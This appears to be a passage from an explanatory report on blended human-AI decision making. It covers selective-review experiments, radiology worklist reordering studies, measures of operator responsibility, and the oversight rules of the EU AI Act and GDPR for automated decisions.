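| AI succeeds | Worker succeeds, with authority | Worker succeeds, AI has authority | Employer earns, worker has authority | Employer earns, AI has authority |
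|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 8.10 | 7.44 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 9.00 | 9.09 |

The worker's extra effort outweighs the occasional choice the employer would not have made, but only with the weaker AI. The employer may even prefer a less reliable AI. When the AI has authority, raising its success rate from 20% to 40% lowers the worker's from 80% to 60% and the employer's earnings from 7.76 points to 7.24. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes so much that the worker puts in more effort to avoid them.

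In the model, blended decision making is better than automated decision making when human effort is valuable and the computer is not too good, because the operator has the final say. The model does not distinguish between approving a default (level 6) and selecting from a list (level 5), so it gives no reason to prefer level 6. The argument for using a weaker computer also depends on the operator's effort rising strongly as the computer gets worse.

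An experiment on fact-checking found a weaker effect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), paid online participants judged whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This made their own information only slightly less accurate. Putting too much weight on that information caused more errors than the reduced effort did. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely true, 16% were false.

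### Checking some decisions instead of all

Selective review, in which people check only some decisions, can help even if checking everything does harm. Suppose a computer makes 80 routine choices, of which 5% are wrong, and 20 doubtful ones, of which 30% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%. If the operator from the first example checks everything, the result falls by 30 points, because checking the routine choices loses 52 points and checking the doubtful ones gains only 22. The operator should therefore check only the doubtful ones.

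Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach in a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and the researchers compared their accuracy with the AI's. When the AI's estimated probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added useful information. In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements.

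| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | About 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

This is good evidence for selective review in this task. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points when people decided only the uncertain cases, but it was no better than the AI alone when they decided every case. Showing people the estimate in the uncertain cases made no significant difference. The best possible statistical combination of human and AI judgements would have reached only 75.3% accuracy, so a more elaborate arrangement could have added little.

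The advantage may not last as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. It would still send people a substantial share of statements, though a much smaller one. This estimate assumes fact-checkers like those in the experiment. Experts with information that the AI lacks could remain useful for longer.

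Selective review also needs a reliable way to choose which cases the operator sees. The AI's estimates in the experiment were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. But in the four-task example, the computer could rate B-C-D as certain to be the best order and still be wrong. In that case, a system that referred only low-confidence proposals to the operator would never show the one that needed correcting.

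Another approach is to ask people for the specific facts they are likely to know better. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing which parts of a judgement to send to a human expert. A question is worth asking if the answer would help predict the outcome and the AI's own assessment leaves that answer uncertain. The paper tests the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, by dividing each review into ten aspects. Human judgements on three aspects predicted the outcome as well as judgements on all ten.

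However, the human judgements came from existing reviews, so nobody was responding to a request from the AI. People may judge differently when they know why a case has reached them. For instance, clinicians in the experiment on selective prediction missed more conditions when they knew the AI had withheld its answer.

With this approach, the computer could ask the operator about the weakest assumption in a processing order instead of asking for general approval. In B-C-D, task C finishes exactly at its deadline, so an extra minute on either B or C would make C late, while D has two minutes to spare. The computer could therefore ask only whether B or C might take longer than planned. An operator who knows about C could then correct its planned time without having to work out a better order.

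## What happens when people change a computer's processing order at work?

People who change the order seem to lose time. In a study of 2.4 million medical scans, radiologists who departed from their assigned order read more slowly, and their choices seemed to reflect convenience more than information only they had. When AI software changed the order, urgent scans usually reached a radiologist sooner. But in a large randomised trial of chest X-rays, AI reordering did not significantly speed up cancer diagnosis.

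Radiologists work from a worklist, an electronic queue of scans waiting for a report. They accept the computer's order by opening the top scan and override it by opening another. This differs slightly from blended decision making because the computer only proposes the order and the radiologist does the reading. But researchers can still use it to test, with real work and precise timings, whether people improve a processing order by changing it.

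### Radiologists who left the assigned order

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) studied radiologists whose cases were randomly assigned to them. The practice expected them to read the cases in order of arrival, but they could open any case in their queue. They tended to move up cases they expected to finish quickly and cases similar to the one they had just read. They departed from the order more often when the queue was long or varied, and as they gained experience.

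These departures from the order increased reading times by 13%, according to Pearson in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*. The researchers calculated that keeping to the order could have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profits by 3%.

Comparing cases read in the assigned order with cases read out of order could mislead. A tired radiologist may read slowly and also pick easy cases, so tiredness, not the change in order, would explain the slow reading. Because cases were assigned randomly, chance decided whether a queue contained a quick or similar case further down. Radiologists deviated more when it did, and the researchers used this chance variation to estimate the effect of deviating. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, but it assumes that the presence of such a case affects reading time only by leading the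 radiologist to deviate. That assumption would be wrong if the case distracted radiologists who left it alone.

The paper's online appendix has separate estimates for different kinds of deviation. The table converts one set into percentages for a radiologist with no experience, adjusted for scan type and number of images. The baseline is a case at the front of the queue that is neither similar to the previous one nor the quickest available.

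| Case the radiologist reads | Reading time compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| At the front, similar to the last one | 1% shorter |
| Moved up, similar to the last one | 5% longer |
| Moved up, neither similar nor quickest | 8% longer |
| Moved up, quickest available | 14% longer |

Reading similar cases in a row saves a little time when they happen to arrive that way, but radiologists who searched for a similar case lost more time than they gained. Those who picked the quickest case lost even more time, and their next case also took about 3% longer. With practice, these delays shrank by only about 0.3 percentage points after 10,000 cases.

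The most likely cause is the time it takes to choose. *Discretionary Task Ordering* describes a trade-off between that time and the possible gains from a better order. If a scan takes three minutes to read, 13% is 23 seconds, about how long it might take to look down a list and decide. This time is c in the net-gain formula, and here it was larger than any gain in speed.

Even if changing the order slows reading, it can shorten patients' average wait. Suppose one scan takes 10 minutes to read and another takes 2. If the radiologist reads the long one first, the reports are ready after 10 and 12 minutes, an average of 11. Reading the short one first gives 2 and 12 minutes, an average of 7. Reading the short scan 14% more slowly adds only 17 seconds, so the average wait is still shorter.

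In a busy department, the lost time also delays later scans. In the standard queueing model, if a scan takes 5 minutes to read and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 20 minutes. If every scan took 13% longer, the radiologist would be busy about 90% of the time and the average wait would rise to 53 minutes. Taking short scans first would offset some of this increase. The estimates of reading time do not show which effect is larger, because they do not include how long each patient waited.

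### Knowledge or convenience?

Workers sometimes override the computer's order because they have information it lacks, and sometimes because a different order suits them. Delivery records look the same whether a courier skips a stop because the loading bay is closed until noon or because there is a better place for lunch near the next one.

The radiologists' two habits relied on the type of scan and how long such scans usually take, which a computer can also use. This suggests that the radiologists followed these habits for convenience, or because they mistakenly believed the habits saved time. If grouping similar scans is worthwhile, the software could do it without anybody having to search for them, though the estimated benefit is only about 1%.

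Still, radiologists may have had better reasons for some of the deviations. One of the appendix's models uses the state of the queue, the type of case, the radiologist's identity and several other recorded factors to predict deviations, but together these explain only about 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13). Models of yes-or-no choices often have low R² values, so this doesn't prove that radiologists had private knowledge. But they may have had reasons missing from the data, such as a call from a surgeon who needs a result before operating. Reading that case early could be the right decision even if it slowed the radiologist down.

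Payment can also affect which work people choose. AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology workflow protocols may delay healthcare* describes a study of more than 2.1 million exams from 62 US hospitals. Radiologists working from home logged in to a shared platform and chose which exams to read. Many such radiologists are paid per exam, however long it takes. For example, if a four-minute exam paid $40 and a twelve-minute exam paid $60, the short exam would earn twice as much per minute.

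The platform sorted exams into four priority classes, from highest to lowest: "hyperacute", "stat" (acute conditions that do not threaten life), "expedited" and "routine". Expedited exams have little medical urgency, but the hospital may need the results to discharge a patient and free a bed. Quiroga, one of the investigators, says in WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results* (2023) that the expedited class had the highest percentage of delayed exams and that some delays were very long.

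This fits the idea that people neglect a priority when someone else gets the benefit. The hospital gets a bed freed up, while the radiologist earns the usual fee. But the study was observational, and radiologists who correctly put stat exams first would also delay expedited ones. Almost two-thirds of the exams were stat, so radiologists often had something more urgent to read.

Workers may also change an order to make their own job more manageable. People in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation used delays for this reason, but the delays backfired. They were meant to help the mission, unlike a quick scan chosen for its fee, so a poor override isn't necessarily selfish.

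### Flagging a scan or moving it up

AI triage software checks each scan as it arrives for urgent findings, such as bleeding inside the skull. It can flag an urgent scan and leave the radiologist to decide when to read it, which resembles decision support. It can instead move the scan up the worklist, which is closer to blended decision making because the computer selects first and the radiologist can accept its choice or open another scan.

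O'Neill and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of prioritizing head scans with suspected bleeding at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. They first marked the scans with pop-up flags and later moved such scans up the reading list. Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next* reports that the flags had no effect on waiting times, whereas reordering reduced the wait by 24%, from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes.

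Radiologists could have opened a flagged scan immediately, so they had much the same freedom under both arrangements. The arrangements differed in which scan was at the top of the list, and the reading order changed with it. This suggests that the computer's default largely determined the order. The conclusion is less certain than one from a randomised comparison, because the two arrangements ran at different times and staffing or the number of scans may also have changed.

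Momin and colleagues found a similar difference in a review of 38 studies. Turnaround times fell by 43.7% with systems that reordered the list but by only 7.6% with systems that sent a notification, according to Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The two groups of systems ran in different hospitals, which may account for part of the gap. Yi and colleagues also warn that nearly all the evidence on AI in radiology workflow comes from single hospitals and past records.

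Reading a flag and finding the scan it refers to both take attention. Savage and colleagues (2024) tested triage software for bleeding in the skull and found no improvement in accuracy or report times. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, they suspected that one reason was a widget outside the worklist, which may have slowed people down. The radiologists were also 99.5% accurate, which left almost no room for the software to improve accuracy. Aidoc, which makes triage software, criticised the results.

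A reordered list gets urgent work done sooner because people mostly follow it. If they follow it just as readily when the software is wrong, it will also delay work that should have come first.

### Moving one scan up moves others down

Reordering a list leaves the total reading time unchanged. Suppose ten scans each take 5 minutes to read and the last one shows a bleed. Moving it to the front saves that patient 45 minutes but makes the other nine patients each wait 5 minutes longer, a total of 45 minutes, so the average wait stays the same. The new order is better only because those 45 minutes matter more to the patient with the bleed than to the other nine.

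A 43.7% reduction therefore cannot apply to every scan on a list if reordering is the only change and scans take about equally long. It could apply to the scans that move up, or the software may also have made reading faster.

The benefit shrinks as the software flags more scans. In a list of 100 scans in random order, the average position is 50.5. If the software moves 5 of them to the front, their average position is 3. If it moves 40, their average position is 20.5, because most of them are behind other flagged scans. False alarms therefore reduce this benefit even if a radiologist can dismiss each one in seconds.

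*Advanced machine learning in action* describes an early trial in which a hospital used an algorithm to prioritize 347 routine head scans between January and March 2017. The algorithm upgraded 94 of them to the highest priority. Radiologists found bleeding in 60 of these, including five new bleeds in outpatients, whose scans might otherwise have waited for hours. The median time to interpretation was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for those left as routine, which would include any bleeds the algorithm missed.

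But the algorithm detected only 70% of the bleeds. If those were 60 bleeds, there were about 86 in total, and about 26 stayed in the routine queue. The algorithm also moved up 34 scans that showed no bleed. The difference between 19 and 512 minutes shows that the upgrade changed the reading order, but not how much sooner the upgraded scans were read than they would have been without it.

A maximum waiting time can protect patients whose scans the software wrongly rates as normal. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* tested this in a simulation based on data from a hospital. Without a limit, a missed case could wait much longer than in a first-come, first-served queue, because newly flagged scans kept being placed ahead of it. The limit reduced the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung to 979 minutes, compared with 1,293 and 1,178 minutes under the two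 alternatives. Radiologists could in principle override the order to read a missed case sooner, but the list would not show them which scan to open.

Reordering may add little where urgent cases already come first. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, triage software shortened the delay before radiologists viewed scans of inpatients and outpatients with bleeding. For emergency patients, the reduction was not statistically significant, probably because radiologists already read those scans quickly.

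### Does an earlier report help the patient?

Studies of AI reordering differ greatly in how well they separate the effects of the new order from those of other changes. AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023) describes a study by Kiran Batra and colleagues, who examined scans for blood clots in the lungs before and after a hospital introduced reordering. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design, a trial that randomly switched reordering on or off by the day.

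| Study | Time to report without reordering | Time to report with reordering | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | 59.9 minutes (mean, scans with clots) | 47.6 minutes | Anything that changed between the two periods |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 876 minutes (mean) | 82 minutes | AI also drafted the reports, and the radiologists had seen the X-rays before |
| Woznitza and colleagues | 47.0 hours (median) | 34.1 hours | Little, since AI findings were available on all days |

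The size of the improvement in Batra's study is uncertain. The abstract, which Aidoc reproduces, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 26.0 minutes for the reduction in turnaround time, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. For routine-priority scans during regular hours, the wait fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes, which fits the idea that reordering helps most when the original priority was too low.

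The new order cannot have caused most of the reduction in turnaround time in Sridharan's study. Turnaround time fell by 89% even for normal X-rays, which the software had moved towards the back of the queue. Drafting was probably the main cause, since the median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

If turnaround for critical X-rays had fallen by the same proportion as the overall average, it would have been about 67 minutes. It was actually 42 minutes, so as a rough estimate, moving these X-rays up the order may have saved about 25 minutes. But only 28 of the X-rays were critical, and the turnaround times ran from the start of a reading session, so they don't show how long a patient waited.

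Woznitza and colleagues' trial included 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. AI software looked for abnormalities and, on randomly chosen days, prioritised abnormal X-rays for immediate review. Radiologists and radiographers saw the AI's findings on the other days too, so the trial tested the effect of the order separately from the effect of AI help with reading. Staff could review prioritised X-rays immediately but did not have to.

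Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner with reordering, but this made no detectable difference to what happened next. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed test that normally follows, was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without. The times to referral and treatment and the stage of the cancers did not differ significantly.

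The result for CT scans is quite precise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% reduction to a 2% increase. The result for diagnosis is less precise because only 558 people had lung cancer. Its interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase, and a 17% reduction from 46 days would be about eight days. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out one that patients would notice.

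Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so a faster report could help little unless the next steps also came sooner. In UCLH (2026), a statement from the London hospital trust that led the study, principal investigator Nick Woznitza blames delays after reporting, such as waits for CT appointments and clinic places. National guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 CT scans in the whole trial met that limit.

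An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows that faster reading can help if the rest of the process also changes so that patients don't then wait in a second queue. When radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT scan, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study changed more than the reading order, so it can't show how much of the gain came from earlier reading.

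Even the 13 hours may overstate the time reordering would save if a hospital used it every day. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from days with and without reordering probably waited in the same lists. An X-ray prioritised on Tuesday could then overtake one from Monday, when reordering was off. This would count twice in the comparison, as a gain for Tuesday's group and a loss for Monday's.

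In the trial, the AI's findings also differed from the radiology report in 30.3% of cases. Expert reviewers checked 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81%. But 53 people with lung cancer had X-rays that the AI had rated abnormal and the radiologist had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found an abnormality. Moving an X-ray up the list does not help a patient if the radiologist then reports it as normal. In 22 other cancer cases, the radiologist found an abnormality that the AI had missed, so neither could safely have worked alone.

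### Who has the missing information?

A computer that ranks scans by what it detects in them can leave out facts that a radiologist would consider. O'Connor and Bhalla, two imaging experts quoted in Health Imaging, ask whether a head scan with a bleed should come before a chest X-ray that shows both a collapsed lung and pneumonia. They also ask what should happen if the bleed has grown since the previous day's scan. O'Neill's study provides no answer to such questions because it included only one type of scan. A real worklist may mix many types, each with its own detection software, and somebody has to decide how to combine the rankings.

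Staff in the English trial made a similar point. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at the five sites, some of them twice, for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. One radiologist said that people judge an X-ray together with the patient's age, ethnicity and clinical history, while the software only marks a spot on an image. Staff thought the triage worked, but its usefulness depended on how busy their department was, because a department that already reads every X-ray within the hour has little use for a better order.

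In other cases, the computer has information that the radiologist lacks. At a Harvard-affiliated hospital group, radiologists often read scans in order of arrival without knowing when patients would see their doctors about the results. Researchers changed the software to put scans first for patients with appointments within four hours, then for those with appointments in four to eight hours. After the change, about 56% of the reports were available by the time of the appointment, according to Radiology Business' *Simple IT tweak fuels same-day radiologist reads and clinic visits*.

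This kind of reordering needs only a link between two databases, not AI. It also makes an override riskier, because a radiologist who skips the top scan may not realise its patient is already on the way to the clinic. Showing the appointment time beside each scan would help. According to *Smart worklists improve same day report access*, more than a third of the prioritised reports were still not ready when the patient arrived, and nobody has yet tested whether the result holds elsewhere.

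According to Entrepreneur, Ibanez and colleagues advise managers to find out which overrides are worth keeping by having workers identify when they depart from the assigned order and why they think it helps, and then testing those ideas. If a radiologist keeps moving up scans for patients about to go into surgery, the software can start using the operating schedule. If the reason is usually that the scan looked quick, the estimates above are a reason to leave the scan in its assigned place.

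## Who is responsible for a choice the operator only approved?

The operator shares responsibility with the people who designed the system and decided how to use it. The operator's share depends on what they could have known and done, but people often put most of the blame on whoever pressed "accept".

Suppose the operator approves B-C-D in the four-task example, and task C finishes a minute late. The operator had the formal authority to refuse, whatever they knew about C. This authority is separate from causal influence, which is how much the outcome depended on the operator. An operator who would have switched to A-C-D after hearing about C had real influence, while one who approves whatever appears on the screen had none in practice. Other people assign blame afterwards, and their judgement may not match the operator's authority or influence.

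*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties a person answers for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the example of a weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. The weapon never fires without the operator, but the operator knows nothing that the machine doesn't, so the outcome would be the same if the light were wired to the trigger.

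### Measuring the operator's share

The responsibility model expresses causal responsibility as a number between 0 and 1. It uses entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that you can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. In its simplest form, the operator's share is

H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out, and Y is the computer's choice. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before you know the computer's choice, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know it. If the operator always approves, you can predict the action exactly from the computer's choice, and the operator's share is 0. If the operator ignores the computer completely, knowing its choice doesn't help you predict the action, and the share is 1.

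For example, suppose a computer decides which of two tasks to do first. It picks each task half the time and is right in 95% of cases, whichever task it picks. The operator notices one in five of its errors and never rejects a correct choice, so they agree with the computer 99% of the time. H(Z) is 1 bit, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 8%. The table compares this operator with some others.

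| What the operator does | Choices overridden | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects a fifth of the computer's errors | 1% | 8% |
| Corrects all of the computer's errors | 5% | 29% |
| Overrides 5% of choices at random | 5% | 29% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |

The operator who corrects every error has the same share as the one who overrides at random, because the formula measures how much the operator changes and not whether the changes are good. An operator who checks every choice carefully and finds nothing wrong has a share of 0, so a low share shows that the operator had little effect but not that they were careless.

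Douer and Meyer used the model to predict the operator's share of responsibility when a rational operator and a computer both classify objects as targets or harmless. If both use the same values for each kind of mistake, the share depends mostly on which of them is better at the task. It falls below 20% when the computer's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, and it is close to 0 when the computer's sensitivity is more than three times the operator's.

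Because this model ignores time, it makes no distinction between a computer that waits for approval and one that acts unless stopped. It therefore overstates the operator's influence when the time limit is too short for the operator to check the choice properly.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students in a simulated quality-control job. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green light showed the computer's classification. Students earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for rejecting a good product, and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. The researchers made the task harder for half the students, and every student worked with both a good computer and a poor one.

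The calculated share in the table assumes that the student uses the computer's opinion as well as possible. The measured share is based on what students did. The last column is the average of three ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much the student felt they had contributed.

| Student's d′ | Computer's d′ | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
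| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when weak students worked with the good computer. These students contributed 46% when they should have contributed 12%. Their decisions had a d′ of 2.0, against 2.3 for the computer alone, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. Giving an operator a larger share of the responsibility therefore does not in itself improve decisions.

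Students felt they had contributed more when they actually had, but this feeling depended more on how good they thought the computer was than on their measured share of the contribution. If the same is true at work, a computer with an excellent reputation could make operators feel less responsible even when they still make many of the decisions.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that a human using the system "remains responsible" for the process. With the good computer, the weak students rated their own contribution at only 2.5, but their agreement with this statement averaged 4.3. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the questions differ, and Douer and Meyer found that the patterns matched after rescaling. Still, the ratings suggest that people can hold an operator responsible even when they think the operator contributed little.

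In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two computers that were equally good at telling good products from bad ones. One was set to be extremely cautious and wrongly flagged 65% of good products. The students' measured share was 85% with the cautious computer and 43% with the other. A designer who makes software raise too many alarms can therefore hand most of the decision back to the operator without changing anyone's formal authority.

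### Judging a single decision

An average share cannot settle who was responsible for one bad afternoon. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human and how much from the computer. The other asks how reasonable the human's action was, given what they knew. It compares the expected value (U) of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

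reasonableness = e^U(chosen) ÷ e^U(best)

In the four-task example, suppose the operator thought there was a 10% chance that C would take 5 minutes. B-C-D was then worth 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 15 = 33 points on average, the same as A-C-D. Approving B-C-D was therefore reasonable and scores 1, even if C then finished late. An operator who was certain that C would take 5 minutes gave up 18 points by approving B-C-D and scores almost 0.

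But the result depends on the unit. If we count in tens of points, the score for the operator who is certain is e^−1.8, or about 0.17, although the decision is the same. Anyone who used this number in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the choice of unit.

A more serious problem is that both measures are based on the information the operator actually had. An operator who never looked at C's progress contributed no information and acted reasonably on what they knew, so they are excused under both measures, even though failing to look may be what they did wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on what their job required them to check and whether they had a fair chance to check it.

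### Does the operator absorb the blame?

Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human for a system's failure, even when that person had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

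One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The other readings misled the operators, who thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

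Elish also describes how certification can leave the operator as the only part of a system able to fail. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, the autopilot has worked correctly, and the pilot must have made the mistake. US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

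Elish's closest example to blended decision making is a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would choose when to change lanes, and the driver would approve each change with the turn signal. Having to approve the change could make the driver check the mirror, but it would also mean that the driver had approved any lane change that ended in a crash.

These cases illustrate the idea but cannot show how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to get the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

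Experiments give the argument some support. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash and put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people considered the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Adding a human approver could therefore move blame towards that person even if the approver hardly changes the outcome.

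However, people do not always blame the human more than the machine. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. The more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If that holds for real accidents, evidence of a design fault should reduce the blame placed on the operator, but only if investigators look for that evidence and publish it.

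### Why make anyone answer for an approval?

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. If nobody were accountable for a processing order, a patient who waited too long would have no one to ask for an explanation, and the hospital would have less reason to find out what went wrong.

A duty to approve may also make people pay more attention. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, discusses diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it. This can happen when they share the task with a machine, and it may be one cause of automation bias. Naming one person who has to explain the decision could counteract it. The science students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted fewer flawed suggestions.

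But giving people a duty is not enough to make them pay attention. Airline pilots bear more formal responsibility than almost any other operator, and in Olson and Sarter's simulator they still approved many actions they should have stopped. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an approval only if they had the relevant information, enough time to use it and a practical way to object. If a colleague had told an operator that C would take longer, it would be fair to ask the operator why they then approved B-C-D. If the screen hid the planned length of C, or the operator had 200 orders to approve that hour, the employer and the designer should explain why.

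Investigators can ask the operator to explain a choice without putting all the blame on the operator. They can find both that the operator was careless and that the company designed a job that made carelessness likely.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main oversight duty on the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

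- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 14 covers both vetoing a processing order and replacing it. But it does not generally require anyone to approve an output before the system acts on it, so a system that acts unless stopped could comply. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

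Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and it does not make them personally liable for those they miss. It requires that people be able to override the system, which concerns their authority, the information they have and the system's design. Their actual influence depends largely on how the employer organises the work.

The Act explicitly covers some processing orders. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems for emergency patient triage and systems that "establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency services, as quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Examples on the European Commission's AI Act website show that human approval does not take a system off the list. One is software that listens to queued emergency calls and alerts the call-taker if one seems life-threatening. It is high-risk even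 though the call-taker decides whether to answer that call first.

The same examples include software that ranks applications for income support when an authority cannot process them all at once, because the ranking affects when people get their money. Software that only suggests which official should handle an application falls outside that category. These examples may change because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still open for feedback in May 2026.

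None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. That deadline could matter for emergency dispatch, which public bodies often run.

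### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, lists three exceptions: the person has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law explicitly allows it.

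The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a human who approves everything. Douer and Meyer warn that an organisation could then appear to comply while the human contributed almost nothing. Barot similarly argues that joint decisions work only if the human can fully assess the computer's output.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement in a decision requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change it, so a token gesture does not count. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. SCHUFA, a German agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

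The AI Act and the GDPR can therefore treat the same approval differently. Suppose a computer ranks 300 applications for income support, and an official approves the whole ranking with one click. Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk however carefully the official checks the ranking. Under the GDPR, it matters whether the check was meaningful and whether a low place in the queue significantly affects an applicant. A one-day delay probably would not, but a two-month delay could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

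A regulator could not judge the official's involvement from the number of overrides alone. Better evidence would be which files the official opened, how long the approval took and whether they noticed errors planted in the ranking.
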